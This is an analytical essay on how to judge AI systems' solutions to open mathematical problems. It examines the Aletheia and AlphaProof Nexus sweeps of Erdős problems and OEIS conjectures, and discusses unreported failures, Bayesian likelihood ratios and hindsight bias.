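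This can happen in the gamma model. Suppose the total effort on each conjecture after *t* years is *b*(*e*<sup>*gt*</sup> − 1), so that the hours worked per year grow at a steady rate *g*. Substituting this into the survival formula gives *e*<sup>−*agt*</sup>, an exact exponential in calendar time. With *a* = 0.5, growth of about 1.2% a year produces a half-life close to 117 years. Although difficulty varies enormously between conjectures in this model, the same curve would appear if they were all equally hard and the hours worked per year stayed constant.

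*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists well-known conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. Daniel Quillen proved the Adams conjecture after 8 years and Pierre Deligne the Weil conjectures after 24, while the Heawood conjecture took 78. These periods don't show how many hours of work each proof took. The dates are also often missing. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers that made substantive use of AI, counts 717 named open problems but has no year of proposal for 388 of them.

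The number of years a problem has been open is most useful as a measure of difficulty for famous conjectures that specialists have worked on more or less continuously, because the years then roughly reflect effort. For an obscure question from one of Erdős's papers, the number may only reflect how long ago he wrote it. Half-lives estimated from conjectures famous enough to be on Wikipedia in 2014 should not be applied to obscure problems, most of which would never have entered the sample.

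### Tao's warning about scarcity

In September 2026 Tao warned that the collection of "good, fruitful open problems" is "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" and that such problems could become scarce. This resembles depletion but is a different concern. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he added that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential.

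Tao worries about losing what mathematicians gain from working on a good problem, which is a separate issue from how depletion affects the difficulty of the problems left on a list. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, he argues that solving a hard problem has historically also brought a new technique, researchers who gather around it, students who learn it, and eventually textbooks. If an AI system supplies the proof first, mathematicians may lose their reason to do that work, whether the problem was hard or easy.

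An AI system that solved 200 obscure Erdős problems by routine methods would leave a harder list behind, but perhaps without removing any fruitful question. Tao described the reverse case in September. A young mathematician named Stadlmann published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, and within days several AI companies announced numerically stronger results, according to Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions*. Tao was relieved that she had published before the problem was "contaminated". If the companies had announced their results first, a young researcher would have lost an important result, but the average difficulty of the remaining problems would hardly have changed.

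Curators can refill the long tail by reading more of Erdős's papers, as Bloom does. It is less clear whether anyone can replace the fruitful problems. One Hacker News commenter answered Tao by citing Gauss, who had little interest in Fermat's Last Theorem because he could easily write down many such propositions that nobody could prove or disprove. But Tao's point is that good problems are hard to find, and another commenter quotes him calling the identification of a promising problem "the scarce and precious resource".

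Nobody has counted the fruitful problems, so Tao's warning rests on individual incidents and his own knowledge of the field. New questions keep coming. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* includes 36 problems that mathematicians proposed in 2026, though we can't tell from that number how many will lead anywhere. Tao has since gone further, saying in a lecture on 9 October that blindly optimising problem-solving alone is "now actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics", according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

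Tao fears that mathematicians now have a reason to stop sharing promising directions, and some have already begun to hold back, according to a Vietnamese news report, Kiến Thức's *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng*. If they also keep their failed attempts to themselves, difficulty will become harder to judge, because a problem that has defeated several specialists will look to outsiders like one that nobody has tried.

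## What happened when AI systems tried whole lists

In a sweep, an AI system tries every problem on a list, so readers can count its failures as well as its successes. Three sweeps published in 2026 covered 700 Erdős problems, 353 Lean statements drawn from Erdős problems, and 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Their success rates range from under 1% to 44%, depending heavily on how people chose the problems and defined success.

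### Aletheia and the 700 Erdős problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, DeepMind ran Aletheia, an agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's site. Aletheia's verifier marked 212 answers as potentially correct. Reviewers, mostly non-specialists, quickly narrowed these to 27 candidates. Specialists then reviewed the candidates and consulted outside experts when an answer was correct but might not be new.

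On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues published the failures along with the successes. They graded 200 of the 212 answers and set aside the other 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended.

| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

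Some of the 50 answers in the middle row relied on a mistake in the site's wording or in Erdős's own. More often, the agent had misread a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions that Bloom's site uses. For instance, "convolution" can mean either of two ways of combining sequences, and a question that is hard for one may be trivial for the other.

Of the 13 remaining answers, five were solutions that Aletheia found in published papers. Another four, including the one for Problem 1089, were solutions it worked out itself but that people later found in earlier work. The other four appear to be the first complete solutions to Problems 652 and 1051 and the first correct answers to one part each of Problems 654 and 1040.

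That makes four apparently new results and nine that already existed. The first version of the paper listed five as new and eight as existing. After it appeared, Wouter van Doorn pointed out that the part of Problem 935 Aletheia had solved was almost identical to a question in Problem 367. He had posted the same construction on that problem's page on 20 November, less than two weeks before the sweep. According to its logs, Aletheia never opened the page, and the underlying model's training data ended before he wrote the comment. The team therefore reclassified the solution as an independent rediscovery in its revision of 5 February 2026.

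The count of new solutions was as high as nine before publication. It fell each time because earlier work turned up, not because of an error in the mathematics, and Feng and colleagues describe their classification as at best an upper bound on novelty.

### What the solutions needed

The solution to Problem 397 takes one line to state. Write *C*(*m*) for the number of ways to choose *m* objects from 2*m*. Erdős and Graham asked whether a product of such numbers can equal a product of different ones in only finitely many ways. Aletheia found that for every *k* from 3 upwards,

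*C*(*k*) · *C*(2*k* − 2) · *C*(8*k*<sup>2</sup> − 8*k* + 2) = *C*(*k* − 1) · *C*(2*k*) · *C*(8*k*<sup>2</sup> − 8*k* + 1).

For *k* = 3, the left side uses 3, 4 and 50, and the right side uses 2, 6 and 49. Since *C*(3) · *C*(4) = 1,400 and *C*(2) · *C*(6) = 5,544, the ratio of the first product to the second is 25/99. The formula *C*(*x*)/*C*(*x* − 1) = 2(2*x* − 1)/*x* gives *C*(50)/*C*(49) = 99/25, so the two sides are equal. The same formula proves the general case. Someone still had to find the identity, but as the Chinese olympiad test showed, a talented school student could do it.

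Problem 654 asks whether, among *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one must have nearly *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia placed half the points on the vertical axis, at heights ±3<sup>*i*</sup>, and half on the horizontal axis, at positions ±2<sup>*j*</sup>, with all exponents at least 10. A circle through four of them would need two on each axis, and by elementary geometry a power of 3 would then equal a power of 2, which is impossible. Each point is equally far from the two members of any ± pair on the other axis, so it has at most about 3*n*/4 different distances, and the answer is no. Erdős had called the conjecture "perhaps too optimistic". He had elsewhere asked a version in which no three points lie on a line, and Aletheia's answer to that one was wrong.

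To settle Problem 652, Aletheia had to show that α<sub>*k*</sub> grows without limit. The circles in its proof, fewer than *k*α<sub>*k*</sub>√*n* of them, have at least *k*(*n* − *k*) incidences with the *n* points, meaning pairs of a point and a circle through it. By Pach and Sharir's theorem, *n* points and *c* circles have at most a constant times *n*<sup>3/5</sup>*c*<sup>4/5</sup> + *n* + *c* incidences. With *c* = *k*α<sub>*k*</sub>√*n*, the first term becomes *n*(*k*α<sub>*k*</sub>)<sup>4/5</sup>. Dividing both sides by *n* and letting *n* grow leaves

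*k* ≤ constant × ((*k*α<sub>*k*</sub>)<sup>4/5</sup> + 1),

which gives the lower bound of order *k*<sup>1/4</sup> for α<sub>*k*</sub>.

The only idea needed was that a theorem about points and curves applies. Aletheia misquoted this theorem, citing a 1992 result that the team could not find, with 2/3 for both exponents. With those exponents, the same steps would have given growth of *k*<sup>1/2</sup>, so the claimed rate would have been wrong, but the answer to Erdős's question would still have been yes. While the team was writing its paper, someone else announced a solution by GPT-5.2 Pro that relied on a more recent theorem from 2021.

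Problem 1051, which required more work, concerns an increasing sequence of whole numbers *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>, … and the sum 1/(*a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>) + 1/(*a*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>3</sub>) + …. If *a*<sub>*n*</sub> = 2<sup>*n*</sup>, the sum is 1/6, which is rational. Erdős and Graham asked in 1980 whether the sum must be irrational when the sequence grows much faster, as 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> does. The exact condition is that *a*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>1/2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> eventually stays above some constant greater than 1.

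Aletheia's proof assumes that the sum is a fraction *p*/*q* and derives a contradiction. Dropping the first few terms does not change whether the sum is rational, so we can assume every *a*<sub>*n*</sub> is at least 2. Let *P*<sub>*n*</sub> be the product of the first *n* numbers, and let *R*<sub>*n*</sub> be the part of the sum from 1/(*a*<sub>*n*</sub>*a*<sub>*n*+1</sub>) onwards. *R*<sub>*n*</sub> equals *p*/*q* minus the earlier terms, and multiplying by *qP*<sub>*n*</sub> clears the denominators. So *qP*<sub>*n*</sub>*R*<sub>*n*</sub> is a positive whole number, which means *R*<sub>*n*</sub> is at least 1/(*qP*<sub>*n*</sub>).

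*R*<sub>*n*</sub> cannot be very large either, because the terms after its first add up to at most 1/*a*<sub>*n*+1</sub>. Combining the two bounds gives *a*<sub>*n*+1</sub> ≤ (3/2)*qP*<sub>*n*</sub>, so each product is at most a constant times the square of the previous one. Therefore *P*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>1/2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> approaches a limit, and *a*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>1/2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> also approaches a limit, *L*. The growth condition makes *L* greater than 1.

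Roughly, *a*<sub>*n*</sub> is *L* to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup>, and *P*<sub>*n*</sub> is *L* to the power 2 · 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The first term of *R*<sub>*n*</sub> dominates the rest, so *R*<sub>*n*</sub> is about *L* to the power −3 · 2<sup>*n*</sup>. But *R*<sub>*n*</sub> must be at least 1/(*qP*<sub>*n*</sub>), which is far larger, about *L* to the power −2 · 2<sup>*n*</sup>. This is a contradiction, so the sum cannot equal any fraction *p*/*q*.

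Each step of the proof is elementary. The useful observation is that a rational sum would force the sequence to grow regularly, which the original condition does not require. Feng and colleagues tentatively call the problem "slightly non-trivial" and of mild wider interest. Earlier published work on closely related problems had not settled this one, and they did not think a human argument had directly inspired the proof.

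Mathematicians disagreed even about this proof. Four of the five who graded Aletheia's original answer accepted it, but the fifth objected to a step that the agent had justified only by "standard comparison theorems". They could not settle the matter, so the paper uses the agent's answer from another run. Barreto later checked the solution in Lean. Aletheia, Gemini Deep Think and several mathematicians then generalised it into a research paper. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports formalising that paper with 111 lemmas and theorems.

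The experts judged that none of the four new results would merit a research paper by itself, and that some were student exercises given what was already published.

### Why 13 out of 700 is not a success rate

Thirteen out of 700 is 1.9%, but in five of the 13 the agent found someone else's paper. Such searches are useful and common. *From Solvers to Research* counts 77 Erdős problems for which the community wiki recorded an AI literature search by the end of June 2026. But finding a paper is a different ability from proving a theorem. Only four of the 700, or 0.6%, yielded apparently new results, and only two of those four results settled the whole problem.

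Using 700 as the denominator is no better, because that count relies on the site's uncertain "open" labels. The sweep also did not really test whether Aletheia could answer the intended question in the 50 problems where it correctly answered an unintended one.

The verifier's error rate is also known only for the answers it passed. Of those that people graded, 68.5% were fundamentally flawed. The verifier passed no answer to the other 488 problems, and if it rejected some correct proofs, the sweep undercounted what Aletheia could solve. Estimating a success rate would require people to grade a sample of the rejected answers, as well as a list of problems known to be open and correctly stated.

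### Nine statements from seven problems

Requiring a system to write its proofs in Lean removes most of the work of checking them. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, AlphaProof Nexus, also from DeepMind. The researchers ran it on all 353 statements of open Erdős problems then in the Formal Conjectures library, and it resolved nine.

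In the system described in *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro write proof sketches, which are Lean files with gaps. They revise the sketches in response to Lean's error messages, and can pass a single gap to AlphaProof, a specialised program that searches for a Lean proof step by step. A cheaper model ranks the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system is more likely to build on high-ranking ones. The search ends when a sketch has no gaps left and passes a final check that it proves the right theorem.

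Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars for each solved problem. That figure excludes the cost of finding out which problems the system could solve, which they call a significant investment in itself. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, for example, the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each statement resolved.

The nine resolved statements come from seven Erdős problems, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. The library splits some problems into parts and includes variants of others, each as a separate statement.

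| Problem | What the system settled | Status of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 152, 846 | The problem itself | Resolved |
| 26 | A weaker conjecture, which it disproved | Resolved, because the original must then be false too |
| 741 | Two of three readings of one part | Marked solved, with one reading still open |
| 12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Open |

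Erdős's wording of Problem 741 doesn't specify which kind of "density" he meant. A set's density is the share of the whole numbers it contains. As one counts further, that share may settle to a single value or keep rising and falling, so mathematicians can either require an exact density or use the share's upper or lower limit. The system disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the lower-density version remains open.

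So four of the seven problems were unambiguously resolved. The 353 statements also include parts and variants of problems, so dividing nine or four by 353 doesn't give the share of Erdős problems that the system can solve. The statements were whatever contributors to the library had formalised by then, not a sample chosen to represent Bloom's list. *h1* (2026) reports a later system's proofs of eight targets from the same library, with similar complications. One target was a variant of Problem 138, and two needed corrections to their statements first.

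Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested whether the Erdős problems their system solved had needed such an elaborate system. They gave the problems to a basic agent, in which a language model writes a proof, Lean reports the errors, and the model tries again. The basic agent solved them too. The full system was two to five times cheaper on Problems 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the other problems in the comparison. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent with smaller language models solved any of them.

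This comparison includes only problems that the full system had already solved. It leaves out any that only the basic agent would have solved, so it probably understates how well the basic agent does.

### Sequence conjectures chosen to be little known

The 492 sequence conjectures allow a better comparison, because several AI systems have tried all of them. Tsoukalas and colleagues began with 2,649 open conjectures from the OEIS. They asked Gemini to choose 500 non-trivial, interesting ones that were not famous and looked suitable for automated proof. Gemini also translated these into Lean, and eight were excluded for technical reasons. The selection therefore favoured conjectures that an AI system had a chance of proving and that few people had worked on.

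Most of the conjectures have probably received little attention. In Adamczewski's data, 47% of them concern sequences whose OEIS entries list no links or references, and one prolific contributor, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. Citations of a sequence are only a rough guide, however, to how much work people have done on a particular conjecture about it.

AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44 of the 492 conjectures (9%). Adamczewski then gave the same conjectures to ordinary language models with a few basic tools: a command line with Lean and mathematical software, a text editor, and a display of the remaining budget. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture and could spend up to $50 on it. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. On a random subset of 100, with a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44%, GPT-5.6 Sol 43%, and Gemini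 3.5 Flash 29%.

The conjectures that were solved cost an average of $6 each for GPT-5.5 and $10 each for Opus 4.8, not counting failed attempts. If each of Opus 4.8's 345 failed attempts used its full $50 budget, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 for every conjecture it resolved.

One of Sun's conjectures, from 2018, gives an idea of what these solutions needed. He proposed that every whole number above 1 is the sum of two squares and two numbers from the sequence 1, 3, 10, 35, …, whose terms count the ways to choose *c* objects from 2*c* + 1. The number 800,322,180 is a counterexample. Only the first 16 terms are small enough to use, which leaves at most 136 pairs to try. Subtracting any of these pairs leaves a number with a prime factor that rules out a sum of two squares. A model found the counterexample and proved it for about $7. A person with a computer could probably have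 found it too, though perhaps nobody had looked that far.

Some solved conjectures were not real tests of the models. In 2016 Neil Sloane, the OEIS's founder, suggested that a certain sequence matches one printed in a figure of another paper, apart from a shift in numbering. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the statement that a model proved, for $3, was true by definition. Adamczewski did not check the 492 Lean translations independently and expects some to be faulty. He argues that the faults affect all the models about equally, so they matter less for comparing the models than for estimating how many open conjectures the models can solve.

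He also tested whether better tools would help. Three of the models tried the 100-conjecture subset again with an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and again with a more elaborate agent that could delegate work to copies of itself, keep notes and maintain a task list. Neither change improved their scores. This suggests that solving most of these conjectures did not depend on finding an overlooked paper, unlike the majority of Aletheia's 13, and a larger library helps little when hardly anyone has written about a conjecture. However, a real difference of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed in a set of 100, and the library contained nothing after 2022.

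### What the unsolved problems could still be

Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open through "obscurity rather than difficulty". This is well supported for the nine problems with earlier solutions, which the list's curators had not noticed. The conclusion rests on weaker evidence for the four with new solutions, namely the judgment of experts who had already seen a solution. It fits Problem 1051 least well, because other mathematicians had worked on similar questions.

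Like Bloom's similar judgment, their conclusion covers only problems that somebody has solved. If a system can solve only easy problems, every problem it solves will be easy, whatever the rest of the list is like. Suppose that, of two hypothetical lists of 700 problems, one contains 20 easy problems and a system solves 65% of them, while the other contains 260 and the system solves 5%. The system solves 13 easy problems on each list, but leaves seven unsolved on the first and 247 on the second. Studying the 13 solutions more closely would not help tell the lists apart.

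The team's selection process may also have favoured simple proofs. A long, unfamiliar argument is harder for an AI verifier to confirm and for a non-specialist to judge quickly, so the team was more likely to discard a correct solution if the problem was hard.

Later successes reveal more about the problems the sweep left unsolved. Feng and colleagues list six that other people solved with language models between the sweep's evaluation and the paper's publication: numbers 205, 281, 401, 543, 728 and 729. All six were presumably among the 700. Barreto, who helped solve four of them, stresses that the AI arguments closely follow earlier human ones. At least some of the problems that Aletheia failed to solve were therefore easy to solve with existing methods.

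For the sequence conjectures, too, failure in an AI sweep was an unreliable sign of difficulty. Opus 4.8 resolved at least 103 of the 448 conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus had missed, nearly a quarter of them, using a simpler agent and a language model released about three months later.

In Adamczewski's figures, each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures solved by roughly ten percentage points, with no clear levelling off at $200. Like the gamma model, this suggests a wide range of difficulty rather than a gap between easy and practically impossible conjectures. A model that fails on a conjecture at $50 may therefore succeed at $500, though each further gain costs far more than the last.

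Nobody has published a comparable curve for the Erdős problems, and the OEIS results do not transfer to them directly. AlphaProof Nexus resolved 9% of the OEIS conjectures at roughly $10 per success, compared with 2.5% of the Erdős statements at a few hundred dollars each. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that most Erdős problems remain out of reach and that their successes are concentrated in areas where Lean's library is well developed. Some of the failures may therefore be due to gaps in the library rather than the difficulty of the problems.

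Mathematicians had not ignored every problem that the system made progress on. The system settled two of the three parts of Problem 12, which comes from a 1970 paper by Erdős and Sárközy about sequences in which no term divides the sum of two larger ones. Specialists had returned to the subject for decades, and Tsoukalas and colleagues cite later papers on such sequences from 2001, 2004 and 2016.

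## What a solved problem shows about the system that solved it

Most announcements of AI solutions cover one problem or a few, rather than a whole list. How much a solution shows about an AI system depends on how likely a much weaker system would have been to find it too.

### How much one solution counts

Suppose every problem is either easy or hard, and every AI system is either weak or strong. To use invented numbers, a weak system solves 30% of easy problems and 0.05% of hard ones, while a strong system solves 60% of easy problems and 5% of hard ones. Someone announces that a system has solved a problem, and we want to know whether the system is weak or strong.

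If the problem was equally likely to be easy or hard, a weak system had a 15.0% chance of solving it (half of 30% plus half of 0.05%) and a strong one had a 32.5% chance. The likelihood ratio, which is the strong system's chance divided by the weak system's, is about 2.2. Someone who initially thought the system equally likely to be weak or strong should now put the chance that it is strong at 68%. If the problem was 99% likely to be hard, the chances of solving it are 0.35% for a weak system and 5.55% for a strong one, so the ratio is about 16 and the chance that the system is strong rises to 94%.

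The ratio is 2 for a problem that is certainly easy and 100 for one that is certainly hard. For a problem that is 90% likely to be hard, it is still only 3.4, because a weak system could easily have solved the problem if it was in fact easy. One solution is therefore strong evidence only when people have good reason to think the problem was not easy, and the "open" label is not such a reason.

The solution should also change our view of the problem. Starting from equal chances of a weak and a strong system, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities once we know that the system succeeded:

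| Explanation of the solution | Problem as likely easy as hard | Problem 99% likely to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Weak system, easy problem | 31.6% | 5.1% |
| Weak system, hard problem | 0.05% | 0.8% |
| Strong system, easy problem | 63.1% | 10.2% |
| Strong system, hard problem | 5.3% | 83.9% |

The chance that the problem was easy rises from 50% to 95% in one case and from 1% to 15% in the other. Most of the problems that even a strong system solves on an unsorted list are easy.

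### What hidden failures do to the evidence

Now suppose that a company runs its system on 700 problems, each as likely to be easy as hard, and reports only that it solved at least one. If results on different problems are independent, a weak system has less than a 1 in 10<sup>49</sup> chance of failing on all 700. Both kinds of system would therefore produce the same report almost every time, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Using harder problems makes the report barely more informative. If each of the 700 is 99% likely to be hard, a weak system still has a 91% chance of solving at least one, and the ratio drops from 16 to 1.1.

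A full count of the problems solved would show whether the system is weak or strong. Of the 700 evenly mixed problems, a weak system would solve about 105 and a strong one about 228, and chance would almost never erase that difference.

Far fewer hidden failures can reverse the conclusion. If a system tried ten of the evenly mixed problems and solved one, the complete result favours "weak" by 3.7 to 1, but a reader who hears only about the success will think the evidence favours "strong" by 2.2 to 1.

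Undisclosed repeat attempts have a similar effect. If a weak system makes 100 independent attempts at a hard problem, it has a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once, almost the same as a strong system's 5% chance on a single attempt. This assumes that somebody can pick out a correct answer among the hundred, which a proof checker such as Lean makes possible.

In his essay for the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complains that most of the evidence on AI and mathematics does not come from controlled conditions. He lists unreported failures and attempts, undisclosed computing costs, unknown amounts of human help, and unclear overlap with earlier literature. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" and add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

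Researchers may leave failures unreported without meaning to deceive anyone. As Tao explained in a social media post, a person or company whose AI tool makes no real progress on a problem has little incentive to report the failure, and such a report is less likely to spread.

Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven tried to fill the gap with a public database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. It showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. But according to the disclaimer on the database's site, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means only that a model produced text claiming a solution. If the 1% to 2% counts such claims, the true rate was lower.

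Published papers suggest far more success. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* covers 717 named open problems and labels 510 (71%) "fully resolved", 93 "partially resolved" and 103 "open". A language model assigned these labels from what the papers' authors wrote, without any check of the mathematics. People seldom write a paper about a problem on which they made no progress, so the 71% is weak evidence of how often AI attempts succeed.

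OpenAI disclosed more than usual about the collection of mathematical results it released in October 2026. According to *From Solvers to Research*, the company posed about 4,000 problems to an internal model, then selected and combined the outputs into 719 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but this is not a success rate, because one family can contain several main claims, their consequences and alternative proofs of the same theorem. The numerator is also not final, since OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error they shared. Still, the number of problems posed shows that the model does not solve nearly everything it tries.

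### Help, earlier work and the lack of a common test

Human guidance can make a weak system perform like a strong one. Adamczewski and Bloom note that mathematically sophisticated users probably took part in many of these projects and did not publish their prompts, so nobody can tell how far they steered the search. The amount of help varies widely. Barreto and Price worded their prompts carefully to make problems seem easier, but Price later gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of Problem 1196, according to Physics World.

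Solutions overlap with earlier work to different degrees. At one extreme, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. At the other, as Adamczewski and Bloom describe it, the model recombines known techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others, shows how hard it can be to place a solution on this scale. In January 2026 Tao called its solution a milestone, because AI had produced it more or less autonomously and nobody had found the result in the literature, although similar results existed. By March it was known that the methods closely resembled those of a 2014 paper by Carl Pomerance, who then released a short note showing that his own methods also solve the problem. The AI solution was still the first to address the problem explicitly. But a problem that can be solved with the methods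 of an already published paper is more likely to have been easy, and for an easy problem the likelihood ratio is close to 2.

Comparing models requires giving them the same problems under the same conditions. The First Proof project does this with research problems that the contributors have solved but whose solutions they have not made public. In the first batch, the organisers could not verify how autonomous the AI systems had been, and correctness was judged by informal consensus. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes how the organisers then ran four systems themselves on ten new problems, with two or three referees reviewing each of the 39 solutions. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that referees judged essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. That total combines the results of all four systems, so it does not show that any single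 system had a 70% success rate.

Five systems tried ten new problems in the third batch, released on 14 October 2026, and *From Solvers to Research* reports that they passed 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 of them. Someone told only that AI had solved nine of the ten wouldn't know that one of the systems had solved none. The best system, ProofCouncil, cost $1,888 to run, while GPT-6 Astra passed seven problems for $36, with one call per problem. The two differed in models, tools and organisation, so the scores don't show what the extra spending bought.

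Announcements that give a problem's age are also misleading, because the number of years a problem has been open is a poor measure of the effort spent on it. The stated age can also be wrong. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* lists 50 problems that authors reported as resolved with AI, ordered by the year they were proposed. The oldest is the "Ramanujan Nagell theorem", dated 1913 and listed as "proved". Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948, so the AI system did not settle a question that had been open for 113 years, whatever it contributed to the paper behind that entry.

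### Tao's caveats and the pattern of January 2026

Tao set up a GitHub page, *AI contributions to Erdős problems*, where volunteers recorded what AI systems had done. He warns there that the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that it is hard to tell in advance how difficult a given problem is without an expert review of the literature. He also cautions that the "open" label is provisional and that some problem statements have flaws an AI system may exploit.

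The page's entries need the same caution. *From Solvers to Research*, which Tao co-wrote, gives the page's last data, from 30 June 2026. They list 57 problems on which AI worked with little human involvement and for which nobody had found comparable literature. For another 24, someone found such literature afterwards, and for 37 it was already known. The largest category, with 116 problems, is collaboration between people and AI. The categories overlap, and the entries include partial, incorrect and unverified solutions. An entry can move to another category when someone finds an old paper. The page does not show how many problems people tried.

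By January 2026, Tao had seen enough cases to notice that the more work AI did, the less difficult or novel the solution tended to be. When AI worked alone, the proofs were short and mostly followed a standard technique, and people later found very similar published results for many of them. AI systems also improved or completed existing partial solutions. People obtained moderately complicated new solutions by working closely with AI tools that supplied key calculations or steps. In the most difficult papers, mathematicians did nearly everything themselves and used AI for tasks such as writing code and finding references.

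Tao thought the pattern was partly a selection effect, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. Autonomous runs are easy to repeat on many problems, so people use them on the long tail, where many solutions are simple. Researchers would then see simple autonomous solutions whether or not the same systems could solve harder problems. Tao estimated that current tools could solve 1% to 2% of the roughly 700 open Erdős problems, or about 7 to 14, with minimal human help.

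Within months, the pattern had clear exceptions. Nature reported that GPT-5.4 Pro's proof for Problem 1196 used a strategy that surprised specialists. Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, had supplied only the problem statement. In May an OpenAI model settled the much better-known unit distance problem. According to Quanta Magazine, Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". A solution that AI finds with little help can therefore be both novel and important.

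Two exceptions do not show that the typical autonomous solution has changed. In First Proof's second batch, the systems still tended to do best on problems structured like results already in the literature, although on three of the ten problems they found arguments different from the human ones. The January observation still seems to describe where AI systems succeed most often, but no longer the limit of what they can do alone.

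### Calling every solved problem easy

People can also be too dismissive of AI solutions. Suppose someone claims that AI systems solve only problems that stayed open through neglect. When a system then solves a famous problem, they conclude that it must have been easy after all, because an AI system solved it. If the claim is defended this way, no result could ever count against it, so it predicts nothing about which problems AI will solve next.

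After a system solves a problem, it is reasonable to raise the estimated chance that the problem was easy. In the example above, that chance rose from 1% to 15%. But raising it from 1% to near certainty because of the solution alone assumes that the system is weak, which is what the evidence was supposed to test.

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told some participants which outcome had supposedly occurred. They judged that outcome more likely than participants who were not told an outcome did, even when the reported outcome was false. People who tried to answer as if they did not know the outcome still gave it too high a probability. In another study that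 year, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their predictions, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

These participants were not mathematicians judging proofs, so the size of the effect in mathematics is unknown. There is still reason to expect it, because a finished proof omits the failed approaches, and a reader who follows each step may conclude that anyone could have found it. Tao worries in his congress essay that AI-written proofs make this worse. People writing up a proof usually leave traces of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark. A polished AI text can make routine and difficult steps look equally easy.

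Hindsight can make readers greatly underestimate what a solution shows about the system that found it. Suppose a problem was 99% likely to be hard, and experts who have seen a solution correctly recognise every easy problem but also call half of the hard ones easy. If they call this problem easy, a reader who trusts them will use the likelihood ratio for easy problems, which is 2. The correct ratio is 9.5, because the experts also call some hard problems easy, and strong systems solve far more of those than weak systems do.

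The simplest remedy is to ask for ratings before anyone has a solution, and to keep the ratings of unsolved problems as well as solved ones. In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt similarly proposed that social scientists collect forecasts of a study's results before running it. Adamczewski and Bloom took this approach by choosing difficult and interesting Erdős problems in advance. They accept that some of their choices may have surprisingly simple solutions, and that a small, overlooked change to existing methods can solve even a famously difficult problem.

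Rating problems in advance prevents people from adjusting the ratings to fit the results, but the ratings can still be wrong. Suppose raters judge each of 100 problems 99% likely to be hard. If they are right, a weak system should solve an average of about 0.35 problems and a strong one about 5.6, and the weak system would have only about a 0.5% chance of solving three or more. But if the raters were overconfident and ten of the problems were easy, a weak system would solve three on average. Someone therefore still has to check how accurate the raters are.

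### Cheap solutions when expert time is scarce

Even if every problem AI had solved were easy, solving them could still be useful. A system that can work through neglected problems for a few dollars or a few hundred dollars each does work that no mathematician was going to do. It can also draw on several fields at once, which matters for problems that stayed open because the people who knew the question did not know the right theorem. On this view, the solutions reveal little about how a system would fare on hard problems, but solving hard problems is not the only ability worth having.

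Experts still have to check the system's answers. Suppose a specialist would need 20 hours to solve an easy problem and one hour to judge an AI answer. The system saves the specialist time only if more than one answer in 20 is correct. In DeepMind's Aletheia sweep, about one graded answer in 15 was correct for the intended problem, and only one in 50 appeared to be new. At an hour per answer, finding one new result would take about 50 hours, in which a specialist could have solved two easy problems. DeepMind needed less specialist time than this because non-specialists quickly discarded most of the wrong answers.

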